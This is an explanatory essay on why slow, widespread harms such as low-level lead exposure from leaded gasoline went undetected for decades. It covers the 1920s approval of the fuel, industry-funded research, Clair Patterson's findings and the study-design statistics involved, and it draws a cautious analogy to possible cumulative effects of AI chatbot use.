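# How slow, widespread harms from a popular technology go unnoticed: leaded gasoline and AI

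## Why small harms to many people are hard to see

Leaded gasoline is motor fuel that contains a little tetraethyl lead (TEL), a compound that prevents engine knock, the early ignition of fuel that can ruin an engine. Refiners in the United States began selling it in 1923 under the name Ethyl. Physicians had known since antiquity that lead was a poison, but they lacked proof that it could damage a child who showed no sign of illness. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that fairly low levels of lead reduce intelligence to 1979, 56 years after the first sale.

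When a harm is spread thinly over many people, nobody can trace a single case to its cause. By contrast, when workers who made TEL began to hallucinate in 1924 and some of them died, newspapers could report on the victims and the factory, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. They could not report in the same way on a child who scored 93 on an intelligence test but would have scored 97 without lead exposure, because nobody could tell which children had lost those points.

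Any harms from artificial intelligence may also be hard to detect. People now consult chatbots daily, and any effect on their judgement, friendships or skills would probably build up slowly and differ between users. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why such effects would be hard to see. No striking event draws attention to them, other causes are always present, and testing a single answer is much easier than measuring a change in a person over months. If a user becomes more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Li and colleagues do not assume that repeated use does harm, and the comparison with lead is no evidence that it does. Researchers have established that lead does damage, but most of the suspected effects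 of AI are still open questions, and some may turn out to be benefits.

### Four obstacles

A diffuse harm can stay hidden because the effect appears long after the exposure, because the outcome is also common without the exposure, because there are no unexposed people left for comparison, or because nobody recorded the baseline, the level of an exposure or outcome before the technology arrived. (Exposure means how much of a suspected cause a person encounters, such as lead in the air or hours with a chatbot.) Leaded gasoline had all four problems.

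One of the earliest attempts to judge leaded gasoline by experience failed because the harm took years to appear. In 1925 Emery Hayhurst, of the Ohio Department of Health, argued that 27 months of public sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. But the harm that later mattered most was lower scores on tests that children take years later, and a child born in the month of the first sale was then only two years old. Even the most diligent observer could not have found that harm in 1925. Needleman and Gee describe the general mistake as passing off "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm".

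Even when the effect appears, it may look like something ordinary. Heavy lead poisoning had recognisable signs, such as the limp wrists and stomach pains that Benjamin Franklin noticed in painters and plumbers. A slightly lower IQ doesn't show that lead was the cause, because some children in every population score low for other reasons. Extra deaths or illnesses can also be hard to detect. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives a rule of thumb: extra cases must reach about four times the square root of the usual number to stand out from chance. That means about 895 extra deaths where 50,000 people normally die, but only 40 for a disease that normally kills 100. An extra 500 deaths would therefore stand out for the disease but not among the 50,000.

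Common outcomes are also prone to confounding, in which a third factor affects both exposure and outcome and makes one appear to cause the other. With lead, the obvious candidate is poverty. Bellinger and Bellinger (2006), reviewing the history of lead research, give figures for the blood lead level, the standard measure of exposure, in micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). The median was 15 µg/dL for American preschool children in the late 1970s, and the average was 23 for poor black children. Poor children also tend to have worse schools and health care, so a sceptic could always attribute their lower scores to those. The best way to rule out confounding is a randomised trial, which assigns exposure by lot so that the groups differ only by chance. Researchers could not ethically assign children to breathe lead, so they had to observe the exposures that children already had.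 Bellinger and Bellinger think the close match with animal experiments was critical in making a causal reading plausible. AI is easier to study in this respect, because an experimenter can assign people to use a chatbot or do without one, at least for a few weeks.

To observe a harm, researchers need a control group of people with less or no exposure. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, showed that if everyone in a population has the same exposure, the usual methods (comparing the sick with the healthy, or following groups of people over time) will miss the cause and find only what makes some individuals more susceptible to it. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of tobacco. If everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, researchers would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

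*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that a survey between 1976 and 1980 found more than 5 µg/dL of lead in the blood of 99.8% of American children aged six months to five years. Bellinger and Bellinger describe a 1972 study in which the exposed children averaged 58 µg/dL and the "unexposed" ones averaged 38, with some as high as 55. The two groups did not differ in health, and the study's author blamed the developmental problems in both on poor parenting and deprivation. Today, many of the "unexposed" children would be candidates for drug treatment to remove the lead. Better comparisons, which supplied part of the proof of harm, became possible only after governments had begun to restrict lead and some children's levels had fallen.

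Lead from exhausts reached people whether or not they owned a car. Exposure to chatbots comes mostly from using them, so, unlike with lead, researchers can still compare users with non-users. But non-users probably differ from heavy users in age, work and temperament, and those differences could be mistaken for effects of chatbot use.

Physicians had no record of how much lead human blood contained before industry began to spread it, so they took the average level for the normal one. The median American preschooler of the late 1970s had more than 900 times the estimated pre-industrial level of 0.016 µg/dL, but doctors could not have noticed this from experience because every other patient had a similar level. Researchers need baselines for outcomes as well as exposure. A country that first measures loneliness, or how well its students write unaided, after chatbots are everywhere will have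 trouble telling whether either has changed.

### What a five-point shift does

The following example is arithmetic, not a measurement of an actual population. IQ scores follow a bell-shaped curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores around the average, of 15 points. About 2.3% of people score below 70, which is two SDs below the average, and another 2.3% score above 130.

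If an exposure lowers everyone's score by five points and leaves the spread unchanged, the average falls to 95. A score of 70 is then only 1.67 SDs below the average, and a score of 130 is 2.33 SDs above it. In a population of a million children, the number scoring below 70 rises from roughly 23,000 to 48,000, and the number scoring above 130 falls from roughly 23,000 to 10,000.

Nobody could show that lead had lowered a particular child's IQ. A child who scores 92 might have scored 97 in cleaner air or might have scored 92 regardless, and there is no way to test the same child without the exposure. Five points is also only slightly more than the ordinary measurement error of an IQ test, so some critics dismissed lead's effect as noise. Bellinger and Bellinger reply that the same shift across a whole population doubles the number of children at the bottom of the IQ range and halves the number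 at the top, and that researchers have observed this shift in real populations.

The loss in this example is subclinical, meaning that it is a real loss of function but too small for a doctor to diagnose in one patient. Because the term describes the individual patient, it is a poor guide to the total harm. A mild effect can still add up to a large burden if it is common enough. Holtcamp (2012) makes this point in *Brain Tax* about the phrase "clinically insignificant", which many researchers apply to the effects of chemicals on children's development.

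### How many people a study needs

How large must a study be to find a small difference between two groups? Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave statisticians a formula to memorise:

n ≈ 16 × (SD ÷ difference)²

Here n is the number of people in each group. The formula is for researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of seeing one where there is none. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up, where 1.96 is the point on the bell curve for the 5% risk and 0.84 is the point for the 80% chance. Lehr calls the result a rough approximation.

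A useful case is a difference of 2.6 points, roughly the average loss per living American if McFarland and colleagues, whom *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites, are right that leaded gasoline cost the population some 824 million IQ points. The sum is 16 × (15 ÷ 2.6)², or about 530 people in each group. Other differences give very different answers:

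| Difference in average IQ | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 |
| 5 points | 144 |
| 2.6 points | about 530 |
| 1 point | 3,600 |

Halving the difference between two groups quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Even so, two groups of 530 make a modest study, and a single city could supply that many children. Sample size alone does not explain why the effect of lead stayed hidden for so long. The formula assumes that the control group was not exposed to lead. If the controls had half the exposure of the other group, and the effect is proportional to the dose, the difference would be halved and the study would need more than 2,000 people per group. The formula also assumes that the groups are alike in everything else. Adding people reduces the error due to chance but not confounding.

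### Thresholds and doses

Much of the argument over lead was about whether it had a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. People who believe in a threshold count everyone below it as unexposed. *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* lists the official cutoff for lead in children's blood as 60 µg/dL in 1960, 40 in 1970, 10 in 1991 and 3.5 in 2021. The current figure marks the 2.5% of young American children with the most lead and is not meant as a safe level. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, which pooled data from several countries, reports intellectual deficits even among children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 µg/dL, and no evidence of a threshold.

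Instead of looking for a threshold, researchers can measure the dose-response relationship, which is how the size of an effect changes with the size of the exposure. This works even when nobody is unexposed, because they can compare heavier exposure with lighter and see whether the effect grows. But some results, which Bellinger and Bellinger call controversial, suggest that each additional microgram of lead does more damage below 10 µg/dL than above it. If so, a study comparing children at 20 µg/dL with children at 40 would underestimate the total loss, because it would cover only the flatter part of the curve.

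### Dates

Chemists at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, first tried tetraethyl lead in an engine on 9 December 1921, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The fuel went on sale in 1923. Sales stopped briefly in 1925 while a government panel investigated. In 1926 the panel found "no good grounds" for a ban, though it complained that seven months had been too short for symptoms to appear (Lewis, *Lead Poisoning*, 1985). In November 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the first compulsory limits on lead in all grades of gasoline, which were to fall in steps to an average of 0.6 grams per gallon by July 1978. A US ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, with exemptions for aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats (EPA, 1996). Algeria was the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, and ended sales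 in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

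## How leaded gasoline was approved, 1922 to 1926

### The fuel General Motors set aside

Before General Motors chose lead, its engineers had a fuel that did not knock. In October 1921, two months before the discovery that lead also prevented knock, the researcher Thomas Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline mixed with 30% alcohol. He told engineers there that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages", according to a history of leaded gasoline by the journalism organisation Type Investigations. He had applied for a patent on an alcohol blend in 1920.

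Lead had a large practical advantage over alcohol because it worked in small doses. About 3 cubic centimetres of TEL, costing about a penny, stopped the knock in a gallon of gasoline, whereas alcohol had to make up a sizeable share of the fuel. Charles Kettering, who ran General Motors' research, expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline in 1925. A 30% alcohol blend for every car would have taken about 3.6 billion gallons of alcohol.

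Profit mattered too. In *Ethyl*, the historian Kovarik (2005) cites Midgley's 1923 estimate that leaded gasoline could take a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Oil refiners saw alcohol as a competitor and were reluctant to pay for equipment that would have improved gasoline itself.

All this makes the choice of lead understandable, but it doesn't support Midgley's claim to the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that TEL was "the only material available" for the job. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) argues that workable alternatives existed. In the 1930s, English drivers could buy one brand of gasoline with 30% alcohol and another with 16%. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which by then owned half of the company that sold TEL, also owned part of the 30% brand.

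### Warnings, and a study on the company's terms

Scientists warned about leaded gasoline before it went on sale. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that TEL would be a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who headed the service, wrote to the chairman of General Motors to ask whether the company had considered the effect of tiny daily doses. Midgley replied that it had given the question very serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", as Needleman and Gee recount. He still predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

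The company did approach outside experts. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on poison gas during the war, had letters on the subject dating from March 1922. He described them at a 1925 federal conference, recorded verbatim in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Henderson had offered to investigate on the condition that he could work freely, and he thought the other specialists had done the same. The company then dropped the matter.

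The Public Health Service had no money for a study, so Cumming left the work to the Interior Department's Bureau of Mines. General Motors paid for the Bureau's animal experiments. According to Needleman and Gee, the Bureau had to submit drafts for the company's "comments, criticism and approval" and write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. When the Bureau's chief chemist complained of censorship, his director replied that the word "lead" tended to prejudice people. The Bureau later invited Henderson to join the study. He refused because he wanted an unbiased investigation, and soon afterwards lost a long-standing contract with the Bureau and another with Standard Oil.

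### Deaths in the factories

General Motors began selling the fuel in Dayton on 1 February 1923, without waiting for the results. The first people it harmed were the workers who made the additive, TEL, some of whom died at General Motors' plant in Dayton and at a plant in southern New Jersey run by DuPont, a chemical company that owned a large share of General Motors. Few outsiders connected the cases until late October 1924, when five men from Standard Oil's works at Bayway, New Jersey, died within a week. A supervisor there suggested that the men had gone insane because they "worked too hard". On 30 October Midgley poured TEL over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions.

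No government agency compiled a count of the deaths, and the totals still differ. At the 1925 conference, Henderson spoke of 11 to 15 dead. Grace Burnham, director of the Workers' Health Bureau, which studied occupational disease, knew of 11 deaths and added up 149 poisonings from what company speakers had said that morning. Kovarik's later figures for the three sites add up to at least 19 deaths.

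New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. Needleman and Gee also report a ban by New York State, but the state's health commissioner told the conference that the state had banned only the concentrated additive and still allowed the diluted fuel, with restrictions.

The Bureau of Mines published its first results on 31 October 1924, in the middle of the scandal, and judged the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Over about eight months it had exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons to diluted exhaust 188 times, for three or six hours at a time. The animals grew as well as unexposed ones and had no symptoms, and the Bureau's chemists found no lead stored in their bodies.

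Critics thought the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, objected that the Bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up. Henderson objected that the exhaust was too diluted. The Bureau had adjusted the engine to avoid killing the animals with carbon monoxide, and their air contained about as much lead as would be expected in exhaust diluted to 4 parts of carbon monoxide in 10,000. That air was dirtier than the air on a New York street, which had a little over 1 part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, but much cleaner than the air in a garage, which had 10 or 12.

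A second experiment, with five times the usual amount of TEL, produced more evidence for the critics. The animals again looked healthy, but some had stored lead in their bodies. After six months without cleaning, the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5% lead.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

By spring 1925, criticism, notably Henderson's, had persuaded Cumming to call a conference, as the New York newspaper The World reported on 2 May. Three days later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had created to sell TEL, suspended sales. The conference met in Washington for one day, 20 May according to its proceedings, though some later accounts say 24 May. Cumming began by admitting that no federal law let him restrict the product, whatever the experts concluded. He could investigate and inform, but any restrictions would have to come from states and cities. Henderson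 remarked that the government would have had full authority if gasoline were a food.

The industry argued mainly that leaded gasoline would save fuel. Kettering said that cars were getting only about 5% of the energy out of gasoline, and that engines built for a knock-free fuel could be at least 50% more efficient. This mattered because many Americans feared that oil was running out. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called TEL an "apparent gift of God" and said that the company could not justify abandoning it merely out of fear. DuPont's manager said that his firm had corrected the faults in its plant. Midgley blamed the remaining danger on careless handling, which he said discipline could prevent. The companies also said that the diluted fuel had not harmed anyone among the public.

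Henderson answered by calculating how much lead a person would inhale on a busy street. Exhaust from leaded gasoline would carry about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. In ten hours a person breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air, which would contain about half a litre of carbon monoxide at a concentration of 1 part in 10,000. Henderson put the lead at about half a milligram a day. An authority he cited held that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Henderson's estimate was high because it assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe and stayed in the air. The Bureau of Mines had found only about 28% of it in suspension, which would cut the dose to roughly 0.14 milligrams. But he was thinking of people who already carried lead from other sources, for whom even a small addition might matter.

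David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, thought the factories could be made reasonably safe but was much more worried about garages and exhaust. Physicians had observed the effects of lead dust for a century, so he thought the only open question was the size of the hazard. He expected few people to show recognisable poisoning and many more to have vague ill health that doctors would overlook. Hamilton said she knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe, even under medical supervision, and asked how anyone could supervise a whole country. Haven Emerson of Columbia University said the problem was to distinguish "between health and something a little less than good health", which is close to what researchers now call a subclinical effect.

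The only human data before the conference came from Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who worked for General Motors. He had examined 30 men exposed to leaded gasoline and found no sign of poisoning. But when a laboratory analysed samples from ten of them and ten unexposed men, it found lead in both groups. Kehoe concluded that the exposed men's lead was of no particular importance. In the discussion, Edsall rejected the results, saying that something must have gone wrong because careful work elsewhere had seldom found lead in people without a history of exposure. Kehoe's animal experiment had a similar problem. Someone had stored returned cans of TEL in the same room, and the guinea pigs meant to be unexposed had absorbed as much lead as the others.

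### Who had to prove what

Both sides wanted further research, but they disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. Kehoe promised that the company would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone demonstrated an actual danger to the public, and Howard said that only proof of harm should stop the development of TEL. Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that putting TEL in all the country's gasoline would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year, and said that somebody should first show that this would not poison people.

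Francis Patterson, an industrial physician from Philadelphia, raised the best practical objection to a halt. If nobody sold the fuel, where would the evidence about its effects on people come from? Emerson answered that a committee could supply it to selected garages and study the workers there, without reopening sales to everyone. That would have worked for garage workers. It would not have shown what happens to children in a city where every car burns lead, and no study could have shown that before the fuel was in general use. With a diffuse harm, a demand for proof of damage can amount to a demand that the damage happen first. A demand for complete proof of safety has its own difficulty, since a small study cannot rule out a small effect. The critics could reply that lead was already a known poison and that chemists might find a substitute. (In 1976 a US court accepted that regulators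 could act on a risk of harm before the harm was certain.)

Emerson and the New York State health commissioner drafted a resolution that sales should stop until a committee had reported. Howard objected "most strenuously", and a colleague complained that the resolution would force the company to do what it was already doing voluntarily. The delegates settled on a weaker version, in which they asked for a committee of seven experts and endorsed the company's temporary suspension "as wise". At Burnham's request, they added that only public funds should pay for the investigation.

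### Twenty-seven months without a reported poisoning

Hayhurst's argument from experience was the strongest evidence the industry's side had. He had written to the health commissioners of 13 Ohio cities, and all 11 who replied said they knew of no illness from the fuel. Cincinnati, Dayton and Cleveland had made special inquiries. Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the additive for an average of 11 months. Many had splashed it on their skin, but none blamed it for a lasting illness.

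This was good evidence that normal use did not drive people mad, as factory work had, but weak evidence about slower harms. Hayhurst himself conceded that nobody might yet have been exposed for long enough to show the effects of a gradual build-up. Americans had also bought only about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline in 27 months, 2.5% of what Kettering expected them to burn in 1925 alone. The public's exposure up to then was therefore a poor guide to what it would be if the product succeeded.

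The method also depended on doctors recognising lead poisoning. Henderson doubted that one good physician in a thousand would recognise a mild case. He gave the example of the hatters of Danbury, Connecticut, who worked with mercury. Some shook too badly to lift a glass of water to their mouths, yet ordinary physicians had not recognised the cause.

### The examination of 252 men

Edsall sat on Cumming's committee, which was not an industry panel. So did Reid Hunt of Harvard, who had privately warned General Motors about TEL. Clark, who wrote the 1922 warning, took part in the laboratory work. James Leake, a surgeon in the US Public Health Service, ran the investigation, which the Service reported in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

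The seven months often associated with this study are the working life of the committee, from June 1925 to January 1926. Leake's team did not follow anyone for that long. The conference had asked for an answer by 1 January, so the team looked for men who had already been exposed and examined each of them once, in October or November 1925. All 252 were adult men in Ohio or at two lead-using plants:

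| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 |

The design was careful for its time. Each man received a random number, and only the physician who took his work history knew which group he belonged to. The other examiners tested his blood, reflexes, eyesight and the strength of his wrists, which lead can weaken. Laboratory staff in Washington searched blood samples for stippling, the dark specks that lead produces in red blood cells, and spent at least 90 minutes on a slide before calling it negative.

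The study included the factory workers to check that its tests could detect lead, and the tests did. The physicians diagnosed definite poisoning in seven of these workers and slight poisoning in another seven. They attributed no cases to lead in the other four groups. Drivers who used leaded gasoline had no more stippling than drivers who did not. Garage workers had somewhat more, but so did the small group handling ordinary gasoline. Among the men handling leaded fuel, stippling did not rise steadily with exposure.

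So the study gives fair support to the conclusion that two years of driving or garage work with leaded gasoline did not cause recognisable lead poisoning in men who were still at work. It could not have found much else, because it included no children and no intelligence tests. Even with such tests, the groups were too small. By Lehr's formula, a comparison of 77 drivers with 36 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 SD or more, which is between eight and nine IQ points, so a loss of five points would probably have been missed.

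The comparison also left out ambient exposure, the lead that reaches people through their surroundings rather than their own use of the fuel. Drivers in both groups breathed the same city air. Leaded fuel never made up more than 5% of gasoline sales in Dayton or Cincinnati, so traffic put at most about a twentieth as much lead into that air as it would have if every car had burned leaded fuel.

### Approval, and the research that did not follow

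The committee found no good grounds for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. It also warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that longer experience might reveal chronic disease. A second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926. The service then drew up *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* for the states to adopt if they chose. The rules for garages dealt mainly with carbon monoxide.

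The committee closed by asking for public money so that the Surgeon General could continue the investigations. According to the US Public Health Service text, it called such questions "a matter of real importance" because the number of cars was growing so fast. The money did not come, Ethyl went back on sale, and within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead. Needleman and Gee find virtually no independent research on its effects over the next several decades. The companies paid for the studies instead, and Kehoe ran the laboratory that did most of them.

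## Forty years of industry-paid research, and the geochemist who overturned it

### Who paid

Kehoe's Kettering Laboratory stood on the medical campus of the University of Cincinnati, but the university paid for very little of it. Needleman and Gee report that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors started it with a gift of $130,000. Nriagu (1998) reports in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the lead industry also paid Kehoe's salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. While he ran the laboratory, Kehoe was also a professor and Ethyl's medical director, and he became a consultant to DuPont and a corporate officer at General Motors.

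The Public Health Service did not fund the further studies that the 1926 committee had asked for. It took Kehoe's advice that they should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". There was little federal money for research on lead and health until about 1970. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, estimates that industry supplied virtually all the funds for lead research until then and sent most of them to Kehoe. Needleman had spent years fighting the industry over his own research, but Kehoe described the situation in much the same way. He told his university's president that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead, and he told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that makers and distributors of the additive had sponsored most of the work on lead in the general population.

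Some of the industry's influence was hidden. Emery Hayhurst, the Ohio health official who defended the fuel in 1925, was also a paid consultant to the makers of leaded gasoline. He wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the fuel's safety. The historian David Rosner and a colleague exposed the arrangement in the same journal about sixty years later, as Rosner (2026) recalls.

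Meanwhile, sales grew. By the early 1950s, TEL production used more than 100,000 tons of lead a year, twice the amount Joseph Aub had warned of in 1925.

### Kehoe's case

Kehoe had a serious argument, and most specialists accepted it until the late 1960s. He had found lead in everyone he tested, including farmers who lived far from any factory. Soil contains lead, so plants and animals absorb some of it, and people must always have eaten it. Kehoe inferred that the human body could cope with modest amounts of lead.

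His experiments on volunteers seemed to confirm this. He compared the lead that healthy men took in with the lead in their urine and faeces, and found the two amounts nearly equal. He concluded that people live in equilibrium with the lead around them, so ordinary exposure does not build up in the body. He made an exception for the early years of life, before a child settles into this balance, but did not treat it as a reason for concern.

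Kehoe also believed that lead poisoned people only above a threshold. He said in 1965 that he had never seen lead poisoning begin in an untreated child or adult with less than about 80 µg/dL of lead in their blood. The average American had about 25. From experiments in which volunteers breathed lead in a closed chamber, he estimated that air was safe up to about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air then contained roughly 1. He could also point to factories, where doctors had successfully used a cutoff for blood lead to decide which workers were fit to stay on the job. The public seemed safe because its exposure was so far below these levels.

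Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), described a gap in the equilibrium argument in a Caltech radio interview, *About lead in the atmosphere*. The volunteers excreted more lead than researchers could find in their food. The researchers assumed that the surplus came from the air the men breathed and equalled the lead their lungs had absorbed, but nobody had measured that absorption. If the lungs absorbed slightly more than the surplus, the men were storing the difference.

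That difference would have been easy to miss. Patterson estimated that the average American's body stored 200 milligrams of lead. Building up that amount steadily over 40 years means retaining only about 14 micrograms a day. Kehoe estimated that even farmers in rural Mexico swallowed 100 to 150 micrograms a day.

The threshold had a different weakness, because Kehoe defined it by illness that a doctor could diagnose. He had good evidence that nobody became visibly ill below 80 µg/dL, but it could not rule out a subclinical effect at 25 µg/dL. Neither could a perfect factory safety record, since factories employed adults.

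### Two control groups that had lead in them

Kehoe's claim that lead was a normal part of the body depended on whom he chose as unexposed. The "unexposed" men in his early comparison also had lead in their bodies, but they worked in the same Dayton plant as the men who handled TEL. Critics objected in 1925 that everyone in the plant might have breathed TEL fumes.

Kehoe eventually accepted this objection and looked for people who lived far from industry. In 1930 he travelled to a farming area on the plateau outside Mexico City. After checking that it had no factories, mines or water pipes, he collected soil, food and water, along with blood, urine and faeces from the villagers. The samples contained lead. Kehoe reported this as proof that lead was a normal part of the human body, and this claim remained the core of his position for the rest of his career.

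The villagers, however, cooked on lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had analysed the pottery and published the results, and in 1965 he defended his conclusion. He wrote that each household had one large glazed platter, and that years of heat and animal fat had sealed its surface. The villagers ate with folded tortillas and used few dishes, so he thought more of their lead came from earth on their food and fingers, as it would have for the earliest humans.

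This defence is reasonable up to a point, but Kehoe's own figures count against it. When he later analysed the villagers' blood with better methods, he found about 20 µg/dL of lead, which was in the lower third of the American range but more than 1,000 times the estimated pre-industrial level. Either the villagers had absorbed a great deal of lead from human activity, or the laboratory had contaminated the samples with lead, or both. Needleman thinks both happened, because the chemicals, instruments and air in Kehoe's laboratory all contained lead.

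### The cost of exposed controls

Suppose that an exposure lowers average IQ by 2.6 points compared with no exposure at all, and that the loss is proportional to the dose. If the control group has 90% of the exposure of the other group, it has also lost 90% of the points, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.26. By Lehr's formula, the number of people needed in each group rises from about 530 to

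n ≈ 16 × (15 ÷ 0.26)² ≈ 53,000

The difference has become ten times smaller, so the study must be a hundred times larger. More generally, if the controls have a fraction *s* of the exposed group's exposure, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)².

| Controls' share of the exposure | Difference left to find (IQ points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | about 530 |
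| 50% | 1.3 | about 2,100 |
| 80% | 0.52 | about 13,000 |
| 90% | 0.26 | about 53,000 |

Kehoe's villagers, at about 20 µg/dL against an American average of about 25, would fall in the 80% row.

Even 53,000 people per group might not be enough in practice, because a difference of 0.26 points is less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and a tiny gap in schooling or income between the groups could produce or cancel it. The same calculation applies to benefits. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots, comparing heavy users with light users will understate any effect.

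### How contamination became a finding

Patterson came across lead pollution by accident in the late 1940s, when he was a graduate student at the University of Chicago trying to date rocks from zircon crystals about the size of a pinhead. Zircon contains uranium but almost no lead when it forms, and the uranium then decays into lead at a known rate. Patterson's fellow student George Tilton measured the uranium, and Patterson measured the lead. They practised on a rock whose age they already knew, so they could calculate how much lead it should contain, but Patterson kept finding more than that.

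Patterson spent years tracking down the excess lead, and in a 1995 interview for Caltech's oral history archive he explained why it took so long. To find out whether a chemical was adding lead to his samples, he had to measure the lead in the chemical, but measuring it contaminated the chemical. So he had to use simultaneous equations to estimate the sources together. Lead was getting in from nearly everything industry had made, and from people's clothes and hair.

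So he built one of the first clean laboratories, at Caltech. He filtered the air, purified the water and chemicals, and had his staff wear gowns and masks. This let him measure the tiny amount of lead in an iron meteorite and work out the age of the Earth, about 4.5 billion years. He also realised that the tens of thousands of published measurements of lead in ordinary things were probably wrong, because the chemists had unknowingly measured lead from their own laboratories.

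Patterson had been trying to date rocks, but he suspected that the lead contaminating everything that came into his laboratory had also contaminated everything outside.

### Seawater, snow and the source of the lead

He tested the idea on the oceans. From dated layers of sediment, he estimated that about 10,000 tons of lead had settled to the sea floor each year in the distant past. Other scientists' measurements of river water implied that about 100 times as much was now flowing into the sea. Patterson did not trust those measurements, so he went to sea and collected water at different depths. The surface water contained much more lead than the deep water. Since the two mix very slowly, the lead near the surface had to be recent. He extrapolated to all the world's oceans and found that the lead burned in gasoline was more than enough to account for this recent lead.

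A match between two quantities is weak evidence of cause, particularly when one is extrapolated from a few places. Patterson and his colleagues had better evidence from the lead's isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in mass. The mixture of isotopes depends on where the lead came from, so it can help identify the source. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his work, reports that the mixture was the same in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow high on Mount Lassen in northern California. Lead that settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times had a different mixture.

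Polar snow offered a dated record, since each year's snowfall buries the last. Its lead was extremely hard to measure, because the snow contained about a thousandth as much as the "pure" water that other laboratories used as their zero. In Greenland, Patterson's team dug tunnels and shafts, put on acid-cleaned plastic suits, sawed out blocks of ice and shaved off the outer layers. They melted what remained, a cube about two feet on each side, and flew the water to California. The lead concentration in the snow had risen 200- to 300-fold since the 1700s. By Patterson's account, other laboratories could not measure such low levels for about two decades, so until then scientists had to take his word for the result.

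Most of the ice results came after the 1965 paper that made him notorious. When he wrote it, he had only preliminary samples from Greenland, which showed a substantial rise in lead over recent decades. He had to estimate the natural level of lead in people by other means.

### Typical and natural

Patterson published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* in *Archives of Environmental Health* in September 1965. His main claim was that researchers had confused the "typical" level of lead, found in most people today, with the "natural" level, which people had before they began to mine and smelt the metal. Kehoe and others called the typical level "normal", which suggests that it was both common and healthy.

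Every living person was contaminated with lead, so Patterson estimated the natural level by comparing lead with similar elements that industry had not spread so widely. Calcium passes from rock to soil to plants to animals to people, and a little barium travels with it. At each step living things absorb calcium and leave much of the barium behind, so the ratio of barium to calcium is about 100 times lower in the human body than in rock. Lead should behave like barium, but the ratio of lead to calcium in people was about the same as in rock. Patterson concluded that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, roughly 200 milligrams instead of 2.

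He also estimated that a person in an uncontaminated world would absorb about 1 microgram of lead a day from food and 0.004 from air. An American in a city absorbed 20 from food and 10 from air, and a heavy smoker absorbed another 10 from tobacco, because farmers sprayed the crop with lead arsenate.

Patterson's estimate of the natural lead level made Kehoe's margin of safety look small. The average American had about 25 µg/dL of lead in the blood, well below the 50 to 80 that industry doctors associated with poisoning, but Patterson put the natural level at about 0.25. By his estimate, Americans already had a hundred times the natural level, and another two- or threefold increase would make them ill enough for hospital. He thought it unlikely that lead had no effect between the natural level and the level that caused poisoning, and wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic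 lead insult".

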